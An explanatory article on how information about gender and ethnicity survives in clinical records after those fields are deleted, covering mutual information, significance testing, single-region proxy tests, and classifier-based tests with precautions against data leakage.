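# Finding proxies for gender and ethnicity in clinical records by predicting them from the other features

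## What is a proxy for gender or ethnicity in a clinical record?

Developers train statistical models on patients' electronic records to predict medical outcomes such as death in hospital, readmission or the onset of a disease. A developer may delete the gender and ethnicity fields before training to keep the model from treating patients differently on those grounds. Much of the deleted information can remain in the record, because other entries vary with gender and ethnicity. An entry that reveals information about a deleted field is a proxy for that field.

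The following patient is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Age | 31 |
| Gender | (blank) |
| Race and ethnicity | (blank) |
| Diagnoses | Sickle cell disease, asthma |
| Past procedures | Caesarean section |
| Laboratory | Creatinine 0.6 mg/dL |
| Vital signs | Height 163 cm, heart rate 96 |
| Insurance | Medicaid |
| Nursing note | Chest pain, 8 out of 10. Sister visiting. |

A reader can conclude from the caesarean section alone that the patient is almost certainly female. Without it, the reader could still guess from creatinine and height, but less reliably. Creatinine, a waste product of muscle, is lower in women on average, and 163 cm is an ordinary height for a woman but short for a man. Many men have one of these values, but fewer have both. The strong clue to ethnicity is sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that in the United States mostly affects Black patients.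 Without that diagnosis, the reader would have to guess from asthma and Medicaid (the US public insurance for people on low incomes), and would often be wrong.

### What a record contains and what a model does with it

*Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, by Perets, Stagno and colleagues, says that a record usually includes demographics, progress notes, problems, medications, vital signs, past history, immunizations, laboratory data and radiology reports. Before a model can use this information, researchers have to turn it into a table with one row per patient and one column per feature. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) did so for about 5.2 million American primary care patients in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*. The current standard list of diagnosis codes has over 68,000 entries, so they kept 1,000 and gave each a column that holds 1 if the patient has the code and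 0 if not. They added 55 columns for procedures and averaged each patient's vital signs over the years, giving recent readings more weight. They also added columns that mark missing data, since a gap in the record may reflect poor access to care. The table had 1,232 features in total. Notes need a different method, and a simple one is to count how often each word occurs.

A clinical model takes one such row and returns a number, such as the probability that the patient will die in hospital. Training adjusts the weight on each feature until the model's outputs for past patients come close to their known outcomes. Clinicians can use the number to decide whom to watch, test or treat first.

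### Protected attributes, simple proxies and complex proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, add that such attributes define groups with historically different levels of privilege. Gender and ethnicity, as the record states them, are the two at issue here, and the remaining features are everything else in the dataset. (When the question is whether gender can be recovered, ethnicity counts among the remaining features, and the other way round.)

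A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, from which someone can infer a protected attribute more accurately than from the base rate, meaning each group's share of the dataset. Women account for 52.2 percent of the hospital admissions in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, a large public collection of records from a Boston hospital. Someone who always guessed "woman" would be right for that share of admissions, so a proxy for gender has to allow more accurate guesses.

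The base rate also limits how much a feature can reveal about whether a person belongs to a group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper about lending, uses Bayes' rule, which says that the odds of membership after seeing a feature equal the odds beforehand times the strength of the evidence. Suppose a value is 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. Seeing that value raises the probability of membership to 95 percent if the group's base rate is 50 percent, but only to 37 percent if the base rate is 3 percent. To reach 95 percent for the smaller group, the value would have to be about 614 times as common inside the group as outside it. Requiring near-certainty before calling a feature a proxy would therefore miss most proxies for small ethnic groups.

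*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single revealing features, from complex ones. Its example of a simple proxy is a column in US census data that gives each person's relationship to the householder. In that column, 19,715 men and one woman appear as "husband", and 2,328 women and three men as "wife". The same column reveals little about people living outside a family, of whom 6,713 are men and 5,870 are women. Proxies typically have some uninformative values like this, but one revealing value is enough to make a feature a proxy, as Sharma also argues. For example, having the caesarean code reveals gender because almost no one recorded as male has it, but lacking the code reveals little because most women lack it too.

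A complex proxy is a set of features that together reveal the attribute. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that took only boys until a certain year. Attendance and age together reveal the sex of every graduate who is old enough, though neither does alone. The invented patient's height and creatinine are a weaker example. Complex proxies are harder to spot because checking the columns one at a time won't find them.

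Computer scientists call the general situation redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists it among discriminatory practices, alongside redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighbourhoods. In theory, many weak clues can add up to near-certainty. If ten independent features each favoured one group by a factor of 1.5, even odds would become about 58 to 1, or 98 percent. But the features of a record are not independent. A diagnosis of hypertension, a high blood pressure reading and a prescription to lower it give largely the same information. Cheng and colleagues found that medical features added little about race to what names and addresses already gave, so the large volume of data did not lead to near-certainty for their patients.

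### Why deleting the field is not enough

"Fairness through unawareness" means leaving out the protected attribute in the hope that this will make a model fair. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects this approach because of redundant encoding, which means that other features can be used to predict the protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the same reason.

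Suppose that doctors at a hospital gave painkillers to Black patients less often than to White patients in the same pain, a disparity that researchers have documented in emergency departments. A developer deletes the ethnicity column and trains a model to recommend painkillers by imitating those past decisions. Because the decisions varied partly with ethnicity, the model can imitate them more closely by giving weight to other features that vary with ethnicity. A new Black patient therefore still tends to get a lower score than a White patient in equal pain.

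In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit terms such as "Black" and "Caucasian" from the nursing notes of two large hospitals. They found that models could still distinguish Black from White patients, although 42 physicians given redacted notes could not do so accurately. Some of the predictive words were diagnoses, such as sickle cell anemia, asthma and diabetes. Mentions of bruising, redness or paleness, which are harder to justify medically, predicted that a patient was White. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes repeated existing biases in treatment decisions.

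The presence of a proxy does not prove that a model relies on it. Weerts and colleagues separate a proxy's capacity, meaning how well one could reconstruct the attribute from it, from its use in producing a prediction. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) makes the same distinction between a postal code that could serve as a proxy for race and a credit model that uses it as one. Similarly, a model encodes an attribute if its internal values reveal it, and uses the attribute if that information changes the output. A model that predicts recovery from a broken wrist might receive the caesarean code and give it no weight. Deleting the gender field therefore does not guarantee that a model ignores gender, because the remaining features may still reveal it and the model may use that information. Proxy leakage is the information about a removed attribute that is still present in the remaining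 features.

### What the gender and ethnicity fields record

The gender field in a clinical record is often an administrative entry, and it usually matches the sex assigned to the patient at birth. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* distinguishes sex assigned at birth, normally from the appearance of the genitals, from legal sex, which appears on identity documents, and from gender identity, a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither. *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records* (Lau, Antonio and colleagues, 2020) notes that "sex" and "gender" were long used interchangeably for one binary entry. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) reports that the records of 1.5 million adults at Mass General Brigham, a large US hospital system, all had legal sex, but only 20 percent had gender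 identity or sex assigned at birth. A model that "predicts gender" from hospital data is nearly always predicting the administrative entry, which may differ from a transgender patient's gender.

Race and ethnicity are even less settled. They are social categories rather than biological ones, and *Bias in medical AI* notes that "ethnicity" can mean anything from national origin to a government's administrative classes. The recorded value also depends on how staff collect it. At the New York hospital in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, a registration clerk has to remember to ask and feel comfortable asking. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* describes clerks elsewhere who judged by sight. It also cites a comparison of records with patients' own reports, in which the records identified 70.9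 percent of Black patients and 83.8 percent of Hispanic patients and seldom gave either label to anyone else. In *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, a survey at a pediatric emergency department, the record disagreed with the parent for 56 of 206 children, including all 15 whose parents described them as multiracial and not Hispanic.

Researchers then merge the categories further. Cheng and colleagues followed a common convention and labelled every patient who reported Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic, whatever their race, so a Black Hispanic patient does not count as Black. The "other" group in *Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients* combines American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients with patients of unspecified race. A classifier can learn to predict such labels only as the dataset defines them, including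 their errors.

### Measures of prediction and of fairness

Research in this field uses both attribute classifiers, which predict the protected attribute from the remaining features, and clinical models, which predict a medical outcome.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide to the first kind. If 100 of 1,000 patients are Black and 900 are White, a classifier that labels every patient White is 90 percent accurate without having learned to tell the groups apart. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Suppose a classifier gives two Black patients scores of 0.8 and 0.4 for being Black, and three White patients scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The Black patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one Black and one White patient, so the AUC is 5/6,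 or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Adam and colleagues' best model had an AUC of 0.83 at one of their hospitals and 0.78 at the other.

There are several ways to define whether the clinical model treats groups alike. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions. Equal opportunity, proposed by Hardt and colleagues, requires the model to detect the same share of true cases in each group. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are ill. A model that flags 25 men and 25 women satisfies demographic parity. But if it flags 24 of the ill men (80 percent) and only 12 of the ill women (60 percent), it fails equal opportunity by 20 percentage points. Such a difference is called a fairness gap. A flawless model would flag 30 men and 20 women and so violate demographic parity, which is one of Hardt and colleagues' objections to that criterion.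 Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because it assumes the recorded diagnoses are correct.

### The difference from imputation

Researchers have also predicted ethnicity from medical records to fill in blank fields, which is called imputation. In *RIDDLE*, Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018) trained neural networks to estimate missing race and ethnicity from patients' disease histories, because studies of disease that cannot account for these attributes may reach wrong conclusions. According to *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, sex and age are relatively easy to impute from physiology and diagnoses, but race and ethnicity are harder.

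A test for proxies can use the same software as a classifier that imputes missing gender or ethnicity, but the inputs and the interpretation differ. Imputation aims for the best possible guess, so it uses names and home addresses if they are available. A test for proxies should use only the features that the clinical model will receive, and it needs patients whose gender and ethnicity are recorded so that the predictions can be checked. A high AUC is desirable for imputation but a concern in a test for proxies. Cheng and colleagues point out that where race is easy to infer, researchers can measure disparities even in data that lack it, but a model trained on the same data can also discriminate more easily.

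## How does mutual information show which features carry the information?

Before training a classifier on a whole record, researchers often score each feature separately to see how closely it is related to the deleted field. A common score is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable, such as gender, from knowing another, such as a laboratory value. According to *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014), its main advantage is that it responds to any kind of relationship. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) points out that an ordinary correlation coefficient responds only to straight-line relationships. If women mostly had middling values on some measurement and men had either high or low ones, the correlation with gender could be zero even though the measurement would predict gender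 well.

### Entropy and mutual information

The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If S is the protected attribute and p(s) is the share of patients with value s, the entropy in bits is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where the sum runs over all values of S. A dataset of half women and half men has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. With 90 percent women the entropy is 0.47 bits, because "woman" is usually the right guess, and with women only it is zero.

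The conditional entropy H(S|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows feature X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;S) = H(S) − H(S|X)

It is zero only if the feature and the attribute are independent.

For example, an invented dataset contains the records of 500 women and 500 men. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, tends to be lower in women, and 300 of the women and 150 of the men have a low value. Twenty of the women and none of the men have a pregnancy code.

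| Value | Women | Men | Share of patients | Remaining entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low haemoglobin | 300 | 150 | 45% | 0.918 |
| Haemoglobin not low | 200 | 350 | 55% | 0.946 |
| Pregnancy code | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| No pregnancy code | 480 | 500 | 98% | 0.9997 |

For haemoglobin, the average remaining entropy is 0.45 × 0.918 + 0.55 × 0.946, or 0.933 bits. The entropy without the feature was 1 bit, so the mutual information is about 0.067 bits. Even this small amount makes guesses noticeably more accurate. Guessing "woman" for every low value and "man" for the rest is right for 650 of the 1,000 patients, or 65 percent, compared with 50 percent without the haemoglobin values.

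The pregnancy code has a mutual information of only about 0.020 bits, less than a third of the haemoglobin score. Yet it identifies 20 patients as women with certainty, while haemoglobin can't identify anyone's gender with certainty. The code's score is low because it is an average over all patients. The gain is one bit for each of the 20 women with the code, but they make up only 2 percent of the dataset, and the gain for everyone else is close to zero. Guesses based on the code alone would be right 52 percent of the time.

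### The ceiling set by the base rate

A feature cannot remove more uncertainty about an attribute than there was to begin with, so their mutual information cannot exceed the attribute's entropy. The maximum is 1 bit for gender in a balanced dataset and lower for a minority group. *Debias-CLR* (Agarwal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) used mutual information to find the features most predictive of gender and ethnicity. Of its 2,429 hospitalization records, 510 (21 percent) belonged to Hispanic patients, so the maximum for Hispanic ethnicity is about 0.74 bits. For a group with a base rate of 3 percent, it would be 0.19 bits.

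A feature that scores 0.1 bits removes a different share of the uncertainty about gender than about ethnicity. Dividing each score by the attribute's entropy gives this share, which makes the scores easier to compare.

Readers can also misinterpret a score if they mistake its unit. Many programs use natural logarithms and report mutual information in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for the census data in their husband-and-wife example, the UCI Adult dataset of 48,842 people. The relationship column had the highest score for sex, 0.271. Their published counts show that this score is in nats, although they describe the scale as running from 0 to 1 and note that no score came close to 1. The score equals 0.39 bits, and the maximum for sex in this dataset is 0.92 bits, so the relationship column removes about 43 percent of the uncertainty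 about sex.

Weerts and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the counts behind a high score. Here the counts show that "husband" and "wife" account for most of the information. For race, country of birth had the highest score, 0.094, but its counts are less conclusive. All 23 people born in Laos were Asian or Pacific Islanders, but that is too few people to establish a rule.

### Continuous features

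The haemoglobin example has only two values, low and not low, so counting patients is enough. Creatinine or height can take any value in a range, and many exact values occur only once. The usual solution is to sort patients into bins and treat each bin as a category.

The estimate then depends on bin size. If each bin holds a single patient, every bin is all female or all male, and the estimate equals the entropy of gender even for a measurement that has nothing to do with gender. If one bin holds everyone, the estimate is zero. A bin size somewhere in between gives the correct estimate, but Ross found no rule for choosing it. In simulations with 10,000 data points, the best bins held about 100 points for one distribution and about 600 for another, although both datasets had the same size and mix of groups.

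Ross's alternative adapts a method that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, developed for pairs of continuous variables. It does without bins and works patient by patient. Take a woman with a creatinine of 0.6. The program finds the woman with the third-closest value and measures the distance to her. It then counts how many patients of either gender lie within that distance. If women and men are equally common around 0.6, the count will be about six. If only women have such values, it will be three. The patient's contribution to the estimate, in nats, is

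ψ(N) − ψ(Nₛ) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

where N is the number of patients, Nₛ the number with the same gender, k the chosen number of neighbours (here three) and m the count. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm. In a balanced dataset a count of three contributes about one bit, and a count of six contributes roughly nothing. The estimate is the average over all patients. In Ross's tests it was consistently accurate as long as k was a small number.

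Many researchers estimate mutual information with *mutual_info_classif*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. It can cause problems with clinical data because, by default, it treats every column of an ordinary table as continuous, including columns of diagnosis codes that contain only 0 and 1. According to the documentation, treating discrete columns as continuous, or the reverse, usually gives incorrect results. The function also adds small random noise to continuous values to break ties, so scores can change between runs unless the user fixes the random seed.

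### Scores that arise by chance

A feature unrelated to gender will usually still get a positive score. *Spatial-Molecular Information Analysis Based on Histopathological Geometry* (2026) gives an example from pathology. Suppose 18 percent of cells test positive for a marker at every distance from a tissue boundary. A sample might show 15 percent at one distance and 21 percent at another, and the formula counts these chance differences as information. Similarly, in any finite set of records, a few more women than men will have some irrelevant diagnosis by chance.

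Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives a formula for the average size of the error. With r values of the feature, s values of the attribute and n patients, it is approximately

(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n

in nats. For a feature with two values and 1,000 patients, this is 0.0005 nats, which is negligible. But a meaningless code with 100 possible values would score about 0.05 nats, or 0.071 bits, on average. It would rank above haemoglobin in the invented dataset.

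The error matters most when the true relationship is weak. In Bâ's example, drivers' age and the severity of their insurance claims have a true mutual information of 0.0097 nats, but with 100 drivers the average error is 0.03, three times as large. Bâ corrects for this by subtracting the expected error from the estimate. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) uses the same correction, with an adjustment for small datasets in which some combinations of values never occur. Missing combinations are common in clinical data because most diagnoses are rare.

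Subtraction fails when a feature has almost as many values as there are patients. A patient's identification number is the extreme case. Each number belongs to one person, so knowing it appears to remove all uncertainty about gender, and the score reaches its maximum. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks, had the same problem, and none of the corrections it tried fixed the estimate. Repeating the runs didn't expose the error either, because the estimates varied least where the error was largest. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) explains that only repeated values are informative in this situation, so an estimate should depend on the values that at least two patients share. For example, a code that occurs once is no evidence of a link to gender, but a code that occurs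 five times, always for women, is some evidence.

A permutation test checks whether a score is higher than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the gender column among patients and recalculates the mutual information. Shuffling destroys any real link between gender and the codes but keeps the number of women and men and the frequency of each code. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the researcher can see how often a shuffled score was at least as high as the real one. If a patient has several admissions, all of them should be given the same gender in each shuffle. Otherwise the test treats them as separate people and underestimates the scores chance can produce.

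For large samples, Bâ cites a shortcut based on a theorem by Wilks. When the feature and the attribute are independent, 2n times the estimated mutual information in nats follows a chi-square distribution. With 1,000 patients and two genders, only 5 percent of two-valued features unrelated to gender would score above 0.003 bits, but 5 percent of unrelated 100-valued codes would score above 0.089 bits. The pregnancy code's 0.020 bits are therefore strong evidence of a link with gender, whereas a 100-valued code with four times that score could easily be noise.

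Weerts and colleagues also point out that testing many features can produce false positives. Cheng and colleagues' table of primary care patients had 1,232 features. If none of them were related to gender, about 62 would still pass a test at the 5 percent level. One solution is to record the highest score among all features in each shuffle and accept a feature only if its real score exceeds nearly all of these maxima.

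A feature can pass such a test without being an important proxy because, as Ross notes, even a very slight relationship will be statistically significant in a large enough dataset. Mutual information does not grow with the number of patients, so it better indicates how strong the relationship is.

### Testing the most revealing value

The pregnancy code's low score is correct as an average, so more careful statistics would not solve the problem. An average is the wrong measure for finding out whether a feature reveals anyone's gender. Weerts and colleagues make the same point with marital status in a country that bars same-sex couples from marrying. Gay and lesbian people there are almost all "never married", but straight people may be single, married, divorced or widowed, so the overall association between marital status and sexual orientation is limited.

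In November 2026 Sharma proposed a test that looks only at a feature's most revealing region, meaning a single category or a range of numbers. The test flags a feature as a proxy for a group if

max P(member of the group | X in R) ≥ T

where the maximum is over all regions R. In other words, some region must contain a large enough share of group members. For a numeric feature, the user might divide the patients into ten equal bins and take the bin with the highest share.

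The threshold T depends on the group's base rate π:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The user chooses B, the factor by which a region must raise the odds of membership. Sharma mostly uses B = 19 as an illustration, which gives a threshold of 0.95 for a group that makes up half the dataset and 0.826 for one that makes up 20 percent. The threshold is lower for smaller groups so that the test does not overlook proxies for them.

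In the invented dataset, the test would treat haemoglobin as harmless, because women make up 67 percent of the patients with low values, which only doubles the odds. Women make up 100 percent of the patients with the pregnancy code, which is above the threshold of 95 percent. But a maximum is sensitive to chance, since any category with a single patient has a share of either 0 or 100 percent. Sharma therefore suggests using the lower end of a credible interval, the range in which the true share probably lies. For 20 women out of 20 patients, the lower end is 91 percent, so this more cautious test would not flag the pregnancy code. Reaching the threshold would take 38 patients, all of them women. A clinician would recognise the pregnancy code without the test, but this limitation is serious for less obvious codes.

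Sharma compared the test with mutual information and other measures on synthetic data with 10,000 records, 20 percent of them from the group. The comparison used three kinds of feature. In the first, the probability of membership rose smoothly with the feature's value. In the second, group members were concentrated in one narrow range in the middle of the feature's values. The third was a code that 1 percent of the records had. The results below are for features whose most revealing region raised the odds of membership by a factor of 19.

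| Feature | Highest group share found | Mutual information (nats) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.81 | 0.204 | 0.91 |
| Narrow range | 0.78 | 0.098 | 0.52 |
| Rare code | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.51 |

The rare code has less than a twentieth of the mutual information of the smoothly rising feature, and its AUC is barely better than chance. A developer who set a single cut-off for either measure would probably miss the rare code. The group share is similar for all three.

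The comparison favours Sharma's test, however. Sharma defined the strength of each feature by its most revealing region, which is also what the test measures. The AUC of 0.52 for the narrow range is low partly because Sharma ranked the records by the feature's raw value, and the group members were in the middle. Ranking them by the share of group members in each range would give an AUC of about 0.70. The true share for all three features was 0.826, exactly the threshold, so the average results in the table are all below it. The shortfall is largest for the rare code, the kind of feature the test is meant to catch.

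On the UCI Adult data, the test flagged "husband", "wife" and a rarer value, private household servant, that an average would hide. Of the 242 people with this occupation, 94 percent were women, but its mutual information with sex was only 0.004 nats. For Asian and Pacific Islander people, birth in the United States had a higher mutual information (0.035) than birth in China (0.008), because so many more people were born in the United States. Only 1 percent of the US-born belonged to the group, compared with 97.5 percent of those born in China. Mutual information does not show whether a value makes membership of a group more or less likely.

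Sharma works for Upstart, a US lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on the method. The research used no clinical data, so it is unknown whether the test would be useful for hospital records. The test seems best suited to supplement a ranking by mutual information, because it misses features such as haemoglobin that shift the odds slightly for many patients, and several weak clues can add up.

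### What a ranking of single features misses

Both methods examine one feature at a time, so neither can detect a proxy formed by several features together. Suppose a hospital puts women in ward A and men in ward B from January to June, then swaps the wards for the rest of the year. If the numbers of women and men are steady all year, neither the ward nor the month predicts gender on its own, but the two together determine it.

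| | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 250 women | 250 men |
| Ward B | 250 men | 250 women |

Over the year, each ward has as many women as men, and so does each half of the year. The ward and the date each have zero mutual information with gender. Together they have 1 bit, because the two together determine the patient's gender. Guyon and Elisseeff use the same pattern, with points at the four corners of a square, to show that two variables can be useless separately but useful together. A researcher who discarded the lowest-scoring features before looking at combinations would remove both columns.

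Rankings also make some records look more revealing than they are. Haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red blood cells, closely follows haemoglobin. If it were low in exactly the same 450 patients of the invented dataset, it would also score 0.067 bits, but the two features together would still score 0.067 bits because haematocrit would add no information. Another feature might have the same proportions of low values as haemoglobin among women and among men, but be unrelated to it within each group. It would rank the same as haematocrit, but together with haemoglobin it would score about 0.127 bits.

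Correlation alone does not show whether two features are redundant. Guyon and Elisseeff show that perfectly correlated features are redundant, but that two strongly correlated features can still separate groups much better together than either does alone. This happens when the difference between the two features' values distinguishes the groups.

Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, describe a way to divide up the information that two features contain about a protected attribute:

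I(S; A, B) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Unique information is available from only one of two features, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, a zip code and a county give redundant information about race, while the digits of a zip code may reveal nothing about race on their own but a lot together. The mutual information of a single feature is the sum of its unique and redundant parts, so adding the mutual information of two features counts the redundant part twice and leaves out the synergistic part. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) uses such a decomposition because plain mutual information is unsuitable for judging the discriminatory effect of a set of features.

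A more practical remedy is conditional mutual information, which measures how much information a feature adds to what other features already provide. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) ranks features this way, adding them step by step. Haematocrit would score zero once haemoglobin was in the set, and the date would score a full bit once the ward was. But at the first step the ward and the date both still score zero, so a procedure that stops when no single feature adds anything might never try them together.

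Checking every combination of features is impractical. A table with 1,232 features has 758,296 pairs and about 311 million groups of three, and each additional comparison adds another chance of a spurious result. Larger groups also leave too few patients for each combination of values. Ten features with two values each have 1,024 possible combinations, so in a dataset of 1,000 patients many would occur only once or not at all, and the estimate would rise towards its maximum, as it does for identification numbers. For complex proxies, Weerts and colleagues therefore suggest training a model to predict the protected attribute from all the features and measuring its performance.

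## How does one test whether the remaining features together predict gender or ethnicity?

A classifier trained to predict gender or ethnicity from all the remaining features can find complex proxies that a ranking of single features misses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* uses the classifier's AUC to measure how strongly the features together predict the attribute.

A classifier can also score well for reasons unrelated to proxies, most often because information about the test patients reached it during training. Researchers call this data leakage, which is different from proxy leakage. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites a count of at least 294 affected studies in 17 scientific fields. Most of the precautions below are meant to prevent data leakage, and they only work if applied in the right order.

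### Removing the attribute and its copies

The researcher first deletes the protected attribute and every field that repeats it. A hospital may store gender in the admission form, the insurance file and the header of each report, and notes contain words such as "woman", "he" and "Mrs". If these fields and words stay in, the classifier will use them, and the researcher will learn nothing about less obvious proxies.

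Calculated values can also encode a patient's sex or race. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, and until recently many also used race. A classifier given the estimate, creatinine and age can infer which version of the formula the laboratory used, and therefore the patient's sex.

A caesarean code should stay in the table because it is a proxy for gender, and the test is meant to find proxies. If the researcher deletes a feature from the table, the developer must also delete it from the clinical model's inputs. Otherwise the test will underestimate how well those inputs predict gender or ethnicity.

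### Splitting by patient

The researcher then trains the classifier on some of the data, often 80 percent, and tests it on the rest. One patient can have several hospital stays, usually with the same gender and ethnicity recorded each time. If a patient's first stay is in the training data and the second is in the test data, the classifier can predict the second correctly by matching it to the first.

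*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* illustrates the problem with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that learns from three of them and predicts the fourth is right about half the time, because speed does not separate the groups well. But if each person has ten measurements and the researcher splits the data by measurement, the same person can appear in both the training and test data. The model can then identify each person by their speed, such as 0.4 metres per second for the second healthy person, and accuracy rises to 100 percent. The same would happen if the model were predicting gender.

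Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) found this error in their own earlier work on diagnoses, as they report in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*. Their dataset had 29,083 X-rays from 10,479 patients at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. Each patient had a single set of 11 clinical values, such as age and haemoglobin, repeated on all their X-rays. Patients rarely shared the same set, so it effectively identified the patient. On patients already seen during development, models using these values had an F2 score of 0.930. F2 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed cases more than false alarms. On new patients the score was 0.322, slightly worse than the 0.335 for declaring everyone ill.

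The case is extreme because the values were exact copies. In most datasets, blood pressure and laboratory results change between stays, but height, chronic diseases and past operations mostly don't, and these may be enough to recognise someone. The remedy is to put all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split.

### Selecting features and balancing groups

Any step that uses the gender or ethnicity labels, such as ranking features by mutual information, should come after the split and use only the training patients. If the ranking includes the test patients, some features will score highly partly because they happen to match gender among those patients, and the classifier will look better than it is.

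Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, used ten datasets of measurements from medical scans to test the effect of selecting features before splitting the data. This mistake raised the AUC by up to 0.15, and mutual information was among the selection methods with the largest errors. The error tended to grow as the number of patients per feature fell. In a dataset with 100 patients and about 7,100 features, selecting features before splitting gave an AUC of 1, compared with 0.85 when the data were split first.

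In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), Ankit Sharma compared several such mistakes on eight datasets. Selecting features too early added 1.9 percentage points to the AUC on average. Putting copies of a fifth of the test records into the training data added 1.5 points, but 2.6 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees and can isolate individual records. Replacing each category with the average label of its members, including those in the test data, added the most, 2.4 points on average. A researcher would make this mistake by replacing every postal code with its share of Hispanic patients across the full dataset. The categories in the experiment were random, so the whole gain was spurious. Rescaling the features or filling gaps with medians from the full dataset made almost no difference, since neither step uses the labels.

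Balancing the groups before splitting the data into training and test sets can cause much larger errors. Researchers often add artificial records to a small group to keep a classifier from ignoring it. The usual method, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique), takes a real record from the smaller group, finds similar records in the same group, and creates a new record at a random point between the first record and one of the others. If this happens before the split, an artificial training record may be partly based on a test patient's record, and some of the test records will be artificial too.

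Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, found that oversampling before cross-validation raised the AUC by up to 0.34. In a simulation with random outcomes, where the true AUC is 0.5, this produced AUCs of up to 0.90. The error grew with the imbalance, because a more imbalanced dataset needs more artificial records. Discarding records from the larger group instead caused little error. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, suspected the same mistake in eleven studies of premature birth, many of which had reported near-perfect predictions.

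The error does not always produce a higher accuracy figure. In *Lung cancer risk prediction using interpretable ensemble models*, one model was 93.8 percent accurate with SMOTE before the split and 95.7 percent with SMOTE after it. The two figures come from different validation data, though, since the validation set could include artificial records only when SMOTE came before the split.

A permutation test, like the one for mutual information, can reveal all of these mistakes. The researcher shuffles the gender labels among patients and repeats the entire procedure, which should give an AUC close to 0.5 on average. If the AUC is clearly higher, the classifier is identifying individual patients or using information from the test data.

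### Training and scoring the classifiers

The test should include at least one linear and one non-linear classifier. A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its main limitation, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, is that if two groups have the same average on every feature, the best linear classifier gives everyone the same score. A non-linear classifier can still separate the groups by patterns that a correlation coefficient misses, such as middling values in women and extreme ones in men.

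*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) took an image model's numerical summaries of chest X-rays and removed the information about sex that a linear classifier could use. A linear classifier then predicted sex with an AUC of 0.683, but a small neural network had an AUC of 0.994. Testing only the linear classifier would have suggested that most of the information was gone. Even when several classifiers fail, a different classifier or a larger dataset might reveal a proxy.

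The researcher then compares the model's accuracy with the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. In *Privacy-aware Early Detection of COVID-19 through Adversarial Training* (2022), this guess was right about the gender of 55 percent of test patients and the ethnicity of 67 percent. An accuracy of 70 percent would therefore be a clear improvement for gender but a slight one for ethnicity.

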